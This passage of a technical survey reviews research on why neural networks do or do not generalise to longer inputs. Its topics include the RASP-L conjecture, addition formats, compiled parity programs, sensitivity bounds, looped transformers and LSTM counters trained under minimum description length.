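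Now suppose the input is a b a a. After writing "a b a", the network should output a. But in the input, the first a is followed by b and the second by a, so the last token written no longer determines the next one. Matching the last three tokens would help on short strings, but two symbols form only eight different triples, so any string of 11 or more tokens must repeat one. Matching any fixed number of tokens fails in the same way on long enough strings. The general solution is to look back by exactly the length of the string, which requires the arithmetic on positions that RASP-L forbids.

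Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained networks on both versions and on five other tasks, usually with 20 seeds per setting. They counted an answer as correct only if every token was right.

| Task | Short RASP-L program known? | Training lengths | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | up to 50 | Nearly perfect at 100 |
| Find the most frequent token | Yes | up to 10 | Median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
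| Copy without repeats | Yes | up to 40 | Perfect at 50 |
| Sort | Yes | up to 35 | Strong at 50 |
| Copy with two symbols | No | several, below 50 | Fails at 50 |
| Add decimal numbers | No | several | No better than chance with 5 extra tokens |
| Parity | No | several | No better than chance with 5 extra tokens |

The results match the conjecture, although "no" in the table means only that the researchers could not find a short program. Nobody has a practical way to compute the shortest RASP-L program for a task, and the conjecture doesn't predict how far beyond the training length a network will keep working.

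Variety in the training data also mattered, as counting networks trained on sequences of a single length did not generalise at all. To see what the more successful ones had learned, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues gave them random sequences instead of a proper count. The networks almost always added 1 to the latest number, whatever came before it. They were less reliable at stopping, and those trained on short sequences often stopped too early or failed to stop at the end number. These networks had learned the counting step well but the stopping rule only approximately, which probably explains most of their errors on long inputs.

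Writing out intermediate steps can help or hurt. In a suitable format, it let networks compute parity on longer inputs, where they otherwise failed. But it made them worse at finding the most frequent token, even when only the final answer was graded. The conjecture accounts for both results, because a short RASP-L program can produce the steps for parity but not those chosen for the other task.

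### Adding long numbers

Addition is hard for a transformer partly because of carries. 381 + 618 is 999, but 381 + 619 is 1000, so changing the last digit of the problem can change the first digit of the answer, which the network normally has to write first. The network must also pair up digits with the same place value, which again takes arithmetic on positions.

Writing the answer in reverse makes the carries easy. For 381 + 619, the network adds 1 and 9 and writes 0, then adds 8, 1 and the carry and writes 0 again. It doesn't need to store the carry, because it can work it out from the digits already in the text. If the two digits it last added sum to more than 9, there is a carry. If they sum to exactly 9, there is a carry only when the digit just written is 0.

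Index hints, which are labels placed in front of the digits, remove the other difficulty. With hints and a reversed answer, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = b1a8. The network can find matching digits by looking for equal labels, as in copying without repeats.

With these hints, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues got networks to generalise to random 50-digit problems in either digit order. They then tested problems with the longest possible chain of carries. Most networks with reversed answers solved these perfectly once training included problems of more than 40 digits, but networks with the usual order failed. Long carry chains are rare in random training data. A carry passes through a place unchanged only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens one time in ten, so a carry has to cross five given places in a row only once in 100,000 cases. A shortcut that checks only the next few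 digits is therefore almost always right on such data. When the researchers trained on carry chains of all lengths equally often, networks with the usual digit order generalised too.

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, went further with the same two changes to the format. They trained on 30 million problems of up to 40 digits, and their best network was more than 98% accurate at 100 digits. It used a position encoding called FIRE, which adjusts attention scores by a learned function of distance, together with position numbers drawn at random from a larger range. Without index hints, no encoding they tried let the networks generalise to longer numbers. Networks trained on 10-digit problems without hints often failed on 11 digits because they paired the wrong digits, adding ones next to the correct ones.

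Position coupling pairs digits through the position encoding by giving digits of the same significance the same position number in every summand and in the answer. *Position Coupling* (2024) reports results for networks trained to add three numbers of 1 to 40 digits. One-layer networks still generalised at 100 digits, and three-layer networks reached 90 digits with little variation between seeds.

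In all of these successes, a person had already solved part of the problem. Index hints and position coupling mark which digits belong together, and the network learns the rest of the algorithm in training. Learning the rest is still a real result, but it is different from learning addition from ordinary written sums.

### How much the seed matters

Even with a good format, only some training runs produce a network that works on longer inputs. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten networks on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. All ten reached nearly zero training loss and perfect accuracy on the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely and fluctuated during training. The order of the data also had a large effect, although some starting weights gave good results with every order tried.

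Zhao and colleagues found that networks trained on addition with reversed answers and index hints split into two groups, as their counting networks had. They trained networks from hundreds of random seeds on up to 35 digits and tested them on 40. One-layer networks reached perfect accuracy on the training lengths but never generalised, however wide they were. In networks with eight attention heads per layer, a successful group appeared abruptly at three layers, and the share of successful runs then grew gradually with size. The split remained when they replaced all-or-nothing accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so strict grading did not cause it.

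One layer was enough with position coupling but not with index hints, probably because a network with index hints has to do the matching itself, which takes extra layers.

Training on longer examples of related tasks can help, but not reliably. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), networks trained on reversed addition up to length 16 and on two simpler tasks, addition without carries and computing only the carries, up to length 32. Accuracy on full addition between lengths 17 and 32 varied widely across five seeds with identical data, and it stayed low beyond 32. The shortest-program model can't explain this variation because it predicts one outcome for each training set.

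### A proof for an idealised learner

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned a version of the conjecture into a theorem. They replaced gradient descent with an idealised learner. For each n, this learner considers transformers that accept up to n tokens and keeps those that match the target function f on every input of length n/2 or less. Among these it chooses a transformer Tₙ with

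R(Tₙ) ≤ 1/n + the lowest possible R,

where R is a penalty that grows with the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the amount of attention that depends purely on position.

The theorem concerns functions that a single idealised transformer can compute at all lengths while using positions only through short distances, such as "the previous token", and repeating patterns, such as "every second token". For exactly these functions, R stays bounded as n grows and, beyond some length N₀, every transformer the learner chooses is right on all inputs it can accept. The proof's main idea is that a bounded penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some finite length, so long enough training inputs rule out all the wrong ones.

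Huang and colleagues used C-RASP, a relative of RASP whose programs count tokens and compare the counts, to determine which tasks qualify. A C-RASP program can check whether a string has more a's than b's, or whether its brackets balance, by testing that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end. Every C-RASP program that uses positions only in the two permitted ways satisfies the theorem's condition.

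Copying arbitrary strings and adding n-digit numbers without hints do not satisfy this condition. The proof for copying splits the input in the middle. In the permitted transformers, the second half can receive only about C log N bits of information about the N tokens in the first half, where C does not depend on N. If each token is one of two symbols, copying N arbitrary tokens requires N bits. If C were 20, copying 1,000 tokens would require 1,000 bits, but the second half could receive only about 200.

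Huang and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers on 17 simple languages from an earlier benchmark, using strings of length up to 50, and tested them on lengths from 101 to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalised to the longer strings on those 13 languages but failed on the other four. One of the four consists of strings over a, b and e in which the last symbol other than e is b. A machine with one bit of memory can recognise this language, and transformers can express it, so the failure comes from learning.

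The results match the prediction closely, but the researchers had searched for training settings that worked well at lengths up to 100. The successes therefore show only that suitable settings exist, and other reasonable settings might fail. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) tested the same prediction at greater lengths, training on lengths up to 200 and testing on lengths up to 500. Accuracy stayed high across seeds on languages with C-RASP programs and fell steadily on the others.

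The idealised learner fits every short input exactly and finds nearly the smallest penalty, whereas gradient descent uses only a sample of inputs and may stop at any weights that fit them. Standard training also leaves out the penalty on position-based attention, though Huang and colleagues argue that random starting weights have a similar effect in wide networks because they make such attention weak to begin with. Their transformers also multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, which prevents the dilution described above but is not standard. The theorem describes a single outcome for long enough training inputs, so it can't explain why one seed succeeds where another fails.

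### How long the training inputs must be

The theorem gives no value for N₀, and in practice the training length can matter more than the size of the network. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion weights trained on 15-digit addition could not add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30 digits made it possible to generalise to 60.

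Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, derived the first explicit bounds for transformers with one or two layers. They showed that a short input can stand in for a long one. If a network's output depends only on the proportions of its tokens, an input with 600 zeros and 400 ones gives the same result as one with three zeros and two ones. Two networks that agree on all short inputs must then agree on long ones too. For one layer, a sufficient training length is of the order of the larger of

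2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ²/ε².

Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ the smallest gap between different attention scores, L a measure of weight size, Δ the period of the position encoding, |Σ| the number of possible tokens, τ the range of local attention and ε the permitted error. When the second term is larger, halving the error requires four times the length. These are upper bounds, and real networks may need much less. In experiments, the error levelled off as test inputs got longer, at a lower value when the training inputs were longer. The error was higher for tasks with a longer period or more possible tokens, which is consistent with the formula.

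For deeper networks, Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can take a limit on the size of a C-RASP program and calculate a training length that is sure to identify the program. This holds even for programs equivalent to two-layer transformers. Given an equation in whole numbers, they construct a program that accepts a string only if the counts of its symbols solve the equation. To distinguish this program from one that accepts nothing, the training data must include a solution. If a sufficient training length could be calculated, one could decide whether any such equation has a solution by trying every string up to that length, but deciding this for every equation is known to be impossible.

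The situation is better for fixed-precision transformers, which are closer to real ones. Yang and colleagues proved that a training length exponential in the size of the program is enough for these, and that some programs need it. For example, the number in the rule "at least 1,000,000 a's" takes only 20 bits to write down, but no string of fewer than a million tokens distinguishes the rule from one that rejects everything. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) shows that the required length becomes polynomial if it is measured after compressing the repeated parts of a string.

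*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) derives bounds that depend on both the number and length of training strings. In its experiment on one formal language, lengthening the training strings made better use of a fixed number of tokens than adding more strings did. The test strings were five times longer than the training strings. Some differences between programs appear only on sufficiently long strings, and the number of examples affects how reliably a network learns from those differences.

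### When gradient descent extrapolates without enough data

These bounds give the point at which the data leave only one possible program. Gradient descent might find the right program before that point if its implicit bias happens to favour that program. *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation* (Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and colleagues, 2022) proves that this happens in a much simpler kind of network.

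A linear recurrent network reads one number xₜ at a time and keeps a state sₜ, a list of d numbers. Its weights are a matrix A and two vectors B and C:

sₜ = A sₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

output = C sₜ = CB xₜ + CAB xₜ₋₁ + CA²B xₜ₋₂ + …

The task is to output the latest input multiplied by a fixed number w and ignore all earlier inputs. A network does this at every length if CB = w and CAʲB = 0 for every j ≥ 1. Training on sequences of length k tests the second condition only for j below k.

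If k is greater than d, these checks guarantee the rest. Otherwise, some weights fit the training data perfectly but fail on longer inputs. For example, A can move each number around a ring of d places, with inputs entering and outputs read at the first place. With d = 30 and k = 5, the training loss is zero, but at step 31 the first input returns to the first place and appears in the output.

Cohen-Karlik and colleagues proved that gradient descent avoids such solutions when w is positive, k is at least 3, A starts out symmetric and B and C start out equal. Gradient descent keeps A symmetric and B equal to C. If it reaches zero loss, then CA²B = 0. Because A is symmetric and B equals C, CA²B is the squared length of the vector AB, so AB must be zero. CAʲB is then zero for every j ≥ 1, including values of j too large to affect the training loss.

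The theorem requires the loss to be exactly zero. The same paper describes symmetric weights that have a tiny loss but fail badly, because a small error doubles with every step. If the unwanted contribution from an input two steps back is 0.004, it grows to more than 1,000 times the input after 20 steps.

In experiments, networks with 30-dimensional states trained on sequences of length 5 and kept a low error up to length 15. Their starting weights were random and lacked the symmetry the theorem assumes. The result also held for two common nonlinear recurrent networks and for a task that required some memory. The researchers confirmed that the same networks could fit the short sequences and still fail on longer ones by training them on sequences with deliberately wrong later values. A test up to length 15 would not have detected the 30-place ring, which goes wrong only at step 31. The linear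 network's trained weights, however, showed the pattern the proof predicts. In a separate run with B and C started independently, gradient descent brought the weights close to symmetry by itself, which the theorem does not explain.

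## Parity, where an exact solution exists and training finds another

The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an even or odd number of 1s. It can be computed by reading the string from left to right and flipping a single bit of memory at each 1, or by counting the 1s and checking whether the total is even. Both methods always give the same answer, but a network that has learned one of them from short strings may fail on long strings in a way characteristic of that method, so its mistakes are a clue to which one it uses.

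In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) wrote both methods as programs, compiled them into transformer weights, and compared the results with what training finds.

### Two programs compiled into weights

ALTA is a programming language for transformers. It resembles RASP but allows loops, because the compiled transformer can apply the same layer repeatedly. A program keeps a few variables at each input position. Attention brings in variables from other positions, and a list of transition rules then updates each position's variables.

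In the bit-flipping program, each position has a parity bit, which starts equal to the input bit, and a flag for whether the position is done. A marker in front of the string starts done, with parity 0. At each layer, a position whose left neighbour is done XORs the neighbour's parity into its own and becomes done. On the string 101, the first layer gives the first position parity 1, the second gives the second position parity 1, and the third gives the last position parity 0, because the string has two ones. The program needs one layer per bit but only seven rules.

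One of these rules has four conditions: the position is not done, its neighbour is done, the neighbour's parity is 1, and its own parity is 0. If all four hold, the position's parity becomes 1. The compiler gives the rule one hidden unit in the feed-forward network. This unit adds 1 for each condition that holds, subtracts 3, and clips the result between 0 and 1, so it is active only when all four hold.

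The counting program needs only one layer. Attention averages a value of 1 at the marker with a value of 0 at each one in the string. If there are 18 ones, the average is 1/19. The feed-forward network recovers the count from this average and looks up whether the count is even. The lookup table needs an entry for every possible count, and for strings with up to 20 ones the program has 31 rules.

Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that no one-layer transformer, including this one, can compute parity at every length with fixed weights. They also constructed a four-layer transformer that can, with ordinary attention and no layer normalisation. Two layers are enough under less realistic assumptions.

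### What training finds

Shaw and colleagues trained eight kinds of transformer to compute the parity of strings of up to 20 bits, giving them only the right answers (end-to-end training). The networks had 8 or 40 layers, with or without shared weights across layers, and used either absolute or relative position encodings. All eight were 100% accurate on the training lengths. On strings of 21 to 40 bits, the networks with relative encodings scored between 54% and 65%, and those with absolute encodings scored between 49% and 52%, about what guessing would give.

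The networks with relative positions did better than chance only because some long strings have no more ones than the training strings had. For example, a lookup table learned in training has an entry for 18 ones but not for 24, so the network can get a 30-bit string right if it has 18 ones. Once strings had slightly more than 20 ones, the trained networks gave the same answer to all of them. A network that always answers "even" is right about a string with 24 ones by luck, and wrong about strings with 23 or 25.

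Shaw and colleagues conclude that end-to-end training made every variant behave like the counting program. That conclusion best fits the networks with relative positions. Those with absolute positions failed on longer strings even when the strings contained few ones, probably because training never covered the encodings of the later positions.

Even with relative positions, the learned count seems to be less exact than the program's. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* tested four-layer transformers on recognising strings that contain an even number of a's and no more than a fixed limit. A finite lookup table solves this task at any length, but the transformers did not generalise to longer strings. They did generalise on tasks that required only comparing counts. Unlike the program's average, a trained network's average may depend on how many zeros the string contains.

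### Minimal programs and local optima

A program is minimal for a training set if removing any rule, or any condition of a rule, would change what it computes for some input in that set. A training set gives a network no reason to learn rules that none of its examples use. Shaw and colleagues therefore cut each program down to the parts used on strings of up to 20 bits, then tested the reduced program on longer strings.

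The strings 10 and 11 together trigger all seven rules of the bit-flipping program, so cutting unused rules removes nothing and the program stays correct at every length. In the counting program, cutting removes the entries above 20. If the bit-flipping program instead finds each neighbour by its absolute position, cutting removes the positions that were never used, and the program fails on longer strings.

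Two theorems relate minimality to the training loss, which is the error in reproducing the program's steps plus α times the sum of the absolute values of the weights (an L1 penalty). If the program is minimal and α is between 0 and 1, any small change to a single weight of the compiled feed-forward network raises the loss. This isn't true if the program isn't minimal.

The weights of an unused rule affect only the penalty, so shrinking them lowers the loss. In a minimal program, any small change that reduces the penalty also causes errors. If the penalty coefficient α is 0.1 and a weight moves by 0.01, the penalty can fall by at most 0.001, while the error rises by at least 0.01.

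These results cover only changes to one weight at a time, take the attention weights as given, and assume that the network trains on the program's intermediate steps. Training could stop at a local optimum, but the theorems don't show that gradient descent gets there, or which of two minimal programs it would reach.

Shaw and colleagues supplied the intermediate steps as traces, which record the value of every variable before and after each update. They trained the feed-forward network to reproduce these updates and took all the other weights from the compiler.

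| Training | Up to 20 bits | 21 to 40 bits | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, relative positions | 100% | 54–65% | 48–52% |
| Answers only, absolute positions | 100% | 49–52% | 50–52% |
| Traces of bit-flipping, relative positions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Traces of bit-flipping, absolute positions | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| Traces of counting | 100% | 78% | 50% |

The networks trained on traces succeeded and failed in the same places as the cut-down programs. A network can learn the bit-flipping rules from strings of up to 20 bits when the traces specify the steps and the compiler provides the attention weights. With answers alone, it must also learn the steps and the attention pattern, and training finds a different solution. The best network trained on answers alone reached 65%, compared with 78% for one trained on traces of counting.

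### Fewer layers and more rules

The trained networks behave more like the program with 31 transition rules, which needs only one layer, than like the seven-rule program, which has the fewest rules. This is evidence against a simplicity bias measured by the number of ALTA rules, and it fits a bias towards few sequential steps.

However, only some of the networks could have learned either solution. Bit-flipping needs 20 layers for a string of 20 bits, so the 8-layer networks could not have learned it. The 40-layer network with shared weights and relative positions had enough layers to run the bit-flipping program on every test string, but it scored 54% on the longer ones. Very deep networks can be hard to train, so this score may reflect difficulty finding the deep solution more than a preference for the other solution when training could find both.

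A later experiment supports that reading. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, trained transformers on parity with a loss that also counts the bits needed to describe the weights. Compiled weights needed about 870 bits and were 100% accurate out of distribution. Training from a random start with the same loss produced weights that needed 2.8 million bits and were 60.4% accurate, compared with 56.4% for ordinary training. The compiled weights had a far lower loss, so the poor result came from the optimiser failing to find them, not from the loss function.

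### SCAN

The same thing happens on SCAN, a benchmark that looks more like language. The network translates commands into actions, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. The hardest tests contain sequences longer than any in the training set, or combine familiar words in new ways.

The ALTA program for SCAN parses a command into a syntax tree and then goes through the tree to produce the actions. It gets every example in the dataset right. It still gets all of the hardest tests right when limited to the rules that the training set uses, so the training examples cover every rule it needs. The compiled network has fewer than 2,000 hidden units in its feed-forward layer but may have to apply its layers up to 512 times.

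Shaw and colleagues then trained transformers with an encoder that reads the command and a decoder that writes the actions. The largest had 256 layers in each. All fitted the training set, even those with two layers, but none scored above 13% on the hard tests. Extra layers didn't consistently improve the scores. With shared weights and relative positions, accuracy on longer sequences fell from 11% with 2 layers to 5% with 256. The compiled network has only an encoder, so the comparison isn't exact, but a lack of layers can't easily explain such low scores.

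### Shallow solutions for other automata

Parity is one of many tasks that a finite automaton can solve. An automaton has a fixed set of states and moves from one to the next according to the symbol it reads:

new state = δ(old state, symbol).

For parity, the states are "even" and "odd", and the rule δ switches between them whenever the symbol is 1. Running the automaton directly takes one step per symbol. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can always simulate the automaton with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

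A network can combine the symbols' effects before applying them to a state. In parity, a 1 means "switch" and a 0 means "stay", and two switches in a row amount to "stay". One layer can combine neighbouring symbols in pairs, the next can combine those pairs, and so on, so seven layers are enough for 100 symbols. Many automata need only a fixed number of layers however long the string is, though longer strings may need wider layers.

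Liu and colleagues call these solutions shortcuts because they skip steps, though they can be exactly right on every string of a given length. To see whether training finds shortcuts, they trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to track the states of 19 automata on random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. Training was unstable, and individual runs often did much worse.

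On parity, these networks also learned shortcuts in the usual sense, as their accuracy fell when the share of ones moved away from the one-half used in training. Mistakes were concentrated on strings whose number of ones was rare in training. Only about one in a thousand random 100-bit strings has more than 65 ones, so a network can do very well on random strings without learning to handle 80 ones. Liu and colleagues explain the errors by suggesting that the networks count the ones and then look up the answer for that count, the same method Shaw and colleagues later proposed. Both groups infer this method mainly from where the networks fail, and neither established the full algorithm from the weights.

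An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates its state after each symbol, stayed perfectly accurate on parity when the share of ones changed and when the strings got longer. The training data were therefore good enough for a network with that design.

### Sensitivity to every bit

The lookup account explains why trained networks fail on new counts. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains why any transformer with a fixed number of layers has trouble with parity on long inputs. It uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. For strings of 100 bits, the average sensitivity of parity is 100, because flipping any bit changes the answer. It is about 8 for majority (whether more than half of the bits are ones) and 1 for reporting the first bit.

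If attention averages all the bits in a string, changing a 0 to a 1 moves the average by 0.01 when the string has 100 bits, but by only 0.0001 when it has 10,000. The parity flips in both cases, so later parts of the network have to amplify this tiny difference, and they amplify small errors in the weights along with it.

Hahn and Rofin made this precise by measuring how steep the loss is around a solution. Let T(x) be the network's output on the string x, which is +1 or −1, and let T′(x) be the output after its weights have moved a small distance ρ in a random direction. The sharpness is the average of

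(T′(x) − T(x))²

over all strings and directions. They proved that for a sufficiently wide transformer that computes parity, the sharpness on long enough strings is at least close to 1, however small ρ is. Answering 0 to everything would give the same squared error of 1. A training run that ends very slightly away from an exact solution will therefore fail once the inputs are long enough. For majority and the first bit, the theorem gives no such bound.

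Experiments agree with this at short lengths. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and found that sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For the majority and first-bit tasks, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped when the loss dropped to zero. Gradient descent can find a sharp solution at a fixed, moderate length, but such solutions are harder to find and less likely to work on longer strings.

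The proof covers transformer encoders in the limit of long inputs, and it describes the loss around solutions without following the path of training. It also assumes a fixed number of layers, whereas the bit-flipping program uses more layers for longer strings. Sensitivity therefore helps to explain why shallow solutions break, but not why 40-layer networks failed to learn bit-flipping on strings short enough for them to handle. (The account also predicts the low-degree bias mentioned earlier, since functions of high degree tend to be sensitive to many bits.)

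### Making the network take more steps

A transformer can compute parity in more steps by writing them out. If it writes the parity of the string so far after each bit, the next value depends on only two bits, the previous parity and the new input bit, so sensitivity stays constant however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer this way and found low sharpness even at lengths of around 300. Liu and colleagues combined written steps with attention biased towards recent tokens, and their transformer matched the LSTM's perfect accuracy on longer strings.

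Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derived an error bound for an idealised learner that finds weights with low norm and low sharpness. For parity, the bound grows exponentially with input length if the transformer answers in one pass, but only linearly if it writes out the steps. These are upper limits on the error, so they don't prove that one-pass training fails.

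Training a model to write out its steps requires data that contain those steps. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that avoids this requirement by applying the same block of layers once per bit. After training on strings of up to 20 bits, it was nearly perfect on strings of more than 40. The training loss was computed on its answer after 5 passes for a 5-bit string, 6 passes for a 6-bit string, and so on. The same block had to work for every number of passes used in training, which favours a step that the network can repeat.

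Shaw and colleagues' 40-layer networks with shared weights also repeated one layer, but always the same number of times. Fan and colleagues also fed the original input back in at every pass, started training with short strings and used no position encoding, so the number of passes may not be the only reason for the difference in results. Their success also depends on outside knowledge of the algorithm, because they had to supply the number of steps each string requires during training, and their main tests used the correct number of passes too.

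The networks in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) learned parity on strings of 1 to 40 bits with almost perfect accuracy using only six passes through a repeated block, so they must have combined many bits in each pass. Repeating a block is therefore not enough to make a network process one bit at a time.

Matching the number of passes to the input doesn't guarantee an exact algorithm either. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) tested a looped network on a related task, tracking objects through a series of swaps, with one pass per swap. On 11 to 19 swaps, more than in training, the network got every object right in 90.6% of cases, compared with 28.1% for an ordinary seven-layer transformer. Its accuracy fell to 4.6% on 20 to 40 swaps, and beyond 40 it did no better than the transformer.

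## Counting languages, where training leaves perfect weights

Computing parity takes one bit of memory for a string of any length, but counting takes a number that can grow without limit. The simplest counting language is aⁿbⁿ, which contains the strings of n a's followed by n b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. To predict where such a string ends, a network can keep one counter, starting at 0, that adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b, and predict the end when the counter returns to 0.

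Researchers can write down exact weights for this counter, so they can check whether those weights have a lower training loss than the ones that training finds.

### A perfect counter in an LSTM

An LSTM keeps a list of memory values and updates each of them after every symbol:

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

The forget gate f sets how much of the old value c to keep, and the input gate i sets how much of the new value g to add. Each gate is a sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which lies between 0 and 1, while g lies between −1 and 1. For exact counting, both gates must equal 1, and g must be +1 for an a and −1 for a b. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) describes this method. Lan, Chemla and Katzir built by hand a network with three hidden units that follows it in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language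 Learning* (2024).

A sigmoid gets close to 1 only when its input is large. Lan and colleagues set the input to 127, which leaves the output about 7 × 10⁻⁵⁶ short of 1, and a computer rounds it to exactly 1. On the string aabb, the counter goes 1, 2, 1, 0. The other two memory values stay at 1 and help the output layer identify which part of the string the network has reached.

In the training strings, each a is followed by another a with probability 0.7 and by a b with probability 0.3. Once the b's have begun, the next symbol is always another b if the counter is above 0 and the end of the string otherwise. The hand-built network gives all these probabilities to within about 0.0001. It made no mistakes for n up to 1,500, and its construction works for any n.

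### What training found

Lan and colleagues then trained networks of the same size in 3,360 configurations. They varied the number of training strings, the starting weights, the seed, the L1 or L2 penalty and two other common safeguards against overfitting. They chose the network with the lowest validation loss.

The winner was trained on strings up to n = 21 and selected using validation strings from n = 22 to n = 71. Its predictions were correct up to n = 72, but at n = 73, just beyond the validation range, it predicted the end of the string one b too early.

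Its counter seems to leak. One memory value rose with the a's and fell with the b's, but it didn't reach 73 and ended slightly below 0. Lan and colleagues could not tell what the other two values contributed. *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022) describes how leaks commonly occur when a forget gate slightly below 1 shrinks the count at every step, whatever the symbol.

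Even a tiny leak can cause errors on long strings. If the gate equals 1 − δ, each step removes a fraction δ of the current count. A string has about 2n steps and the average count is n/2, so the total loss is about n²δ. With δ = 0.0001, the count is off by 0.04 at n = 21, too little to affect any training string. At n = 73 it is off by 0.53, which is enough to confuse 1 with 0.

Other experiments gave similar results. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* reports that trained LSTMs clearly used counters, though slightly imprecise ones. According to Lan and colleagues, these networks failed from n = 256 onward. In *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (2018), networks trained on the related language aⁿbⁿcⁿ all reached a similar loss but worked up to different lengths, so training loss is a poor guide to how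 well a network counts.

### Why the perfect weights are not at a minimum

Lan and colleagues attribute these failures to the loss rather than the optimiser. They argue that the perfect network scores worse than flawed ones on standard training objectives, for two reasons.

The first is that a finite sample never matches the true probabilities exactly. The loss here is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the symbol that came next. It is lowest when the predictions match the frequencies in the sample. With 950 training strings, the observed frequency of another a typically differs from the true probability of 0.7 by about 0.008. No training string had more than 21 a's, so a network can also lower its loss by predicting b with certainty after the 21st a, although the correct probability is 0.3. The hand-built network had a training loss of 0.358.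 One trained network reached 0.357, but it predicted only 65% of the predictable symbols correctly on strings up to n = 1,500.

This shows that the perfect network is not at the minimum of the loss, but it doesn't explain the leak. In the hand-built network, someone could change the predicted 0.7 to 0.708 in the output layer and leave the counter alone. The new network would fit such a sample better and still recognise every string in the language.

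The second reason, the size of the weights, applies directly to the counter. Sixteen weights in the hand-built network have absolute values of 127 or 254, totaling 2,413. With the weakest L1 penalty that Lan and colleagues tried, a coefficient of 0.1, the hand-built network's total loss is about 250, compared with 16.7 for the best trained network.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalty is far too strong. A network with all its weights at zero would give each of the three possible symbols a probability of 1/3. Its total loss under the L1 objective would be ln 3, or about 1.1, which is lower than the loss of either of the other networks, even though it has learned nothing.

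A weaker penalty would still pull in the wrong direction, however. The formula for the leak shows how far the hand-built design could count with smaller inputs to the forget gate:

| Input to the forget gate | Share of the count lost per step | Count is off by half at about |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | n = 9 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | n = 105 |
| 15 | 0.0000003 | n = 1,300 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | n = 16,000 |

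An input of about 7 is enough for strings up to n = 21. Increasing it further barely lowers the training loss, since the remaining leak has almost no effect on any training string. Without a penalty the input may keep growing, but more and more slowly, like the weights of the linear classifier in the first section. With a penalty it settles at a finite value, so the counter still leaks. Trained networks needn't follow the hand-built design, so this is only a plausible account of what happens in them.

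The mismatch between loss and counting also occurs in networks without gates. El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023), in *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, studied a recurrent network with a single unit that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. They found that the network counts exactly if and only if its weights meet three conditions. According to Lan and colleagues, the weights that minimise common loss functions do not meet these conditions.

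### Minimum description length

Lan and colleagues propose a different objective, called minimum description length (MDL). It selects the network H that minimises

|H| + |D:H|

where |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the network and |D:H| is the number of bits needed to write down the data D with the help of the network's predictions. A symbol that the network predicted with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 0.51 bits for p = 0.7, 1.74 bits for p = 0.3 and nothing for a certain symbol. The second term is therefore cross-entropy in other units. The first term replaces the L1 or L2 penalty.

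To measure |H|, each weight is written as a fraction. The code for 2/5 has three parts:

1. The sign takes one bit, 1 for plus.
2. The numerator 2 is 10 in binary. Two 1s announce that two digits are coming and a 0 marks the end of the announcement, which gives 11010.
3. The denominator 5 is 101 in binary, so its code is 1110101.

The total is 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 bits. By the same rules, the weight 127 takes 19 bits, and the weight 0.397, or 397/1000, takes 41. L1 and L2 instead penalize 127 more than 0.397. A small weight with many decimals can also store details of the training set, and a penalty on size doesn't discourage this.

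The hand-built LSTM has an MDL score of about 3,920, compared with about 5,880 for the best trained network. They fit the data almost equally well, so most of the difference comes from |H|, the length of the network's description. But ordinary training doesn't favor round numbers. Lan and colleagues rounded the trained weights to fractions with denominators up to 1,000, and coarser rounding might have shortened the description a good deal without changing what the network does.

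They also mapped each objective around the hand-built weights by moving in two random directions. Under L1 and L2, some nearby networks had a lower loss than the hand-built one but worse accuracy. The lowest point on the L2 map had an accuracy of 99.87%, which is exactly the score of a network that predicts b forever and never ends a string. On the MDL map, the hand-built network was the lowest point.

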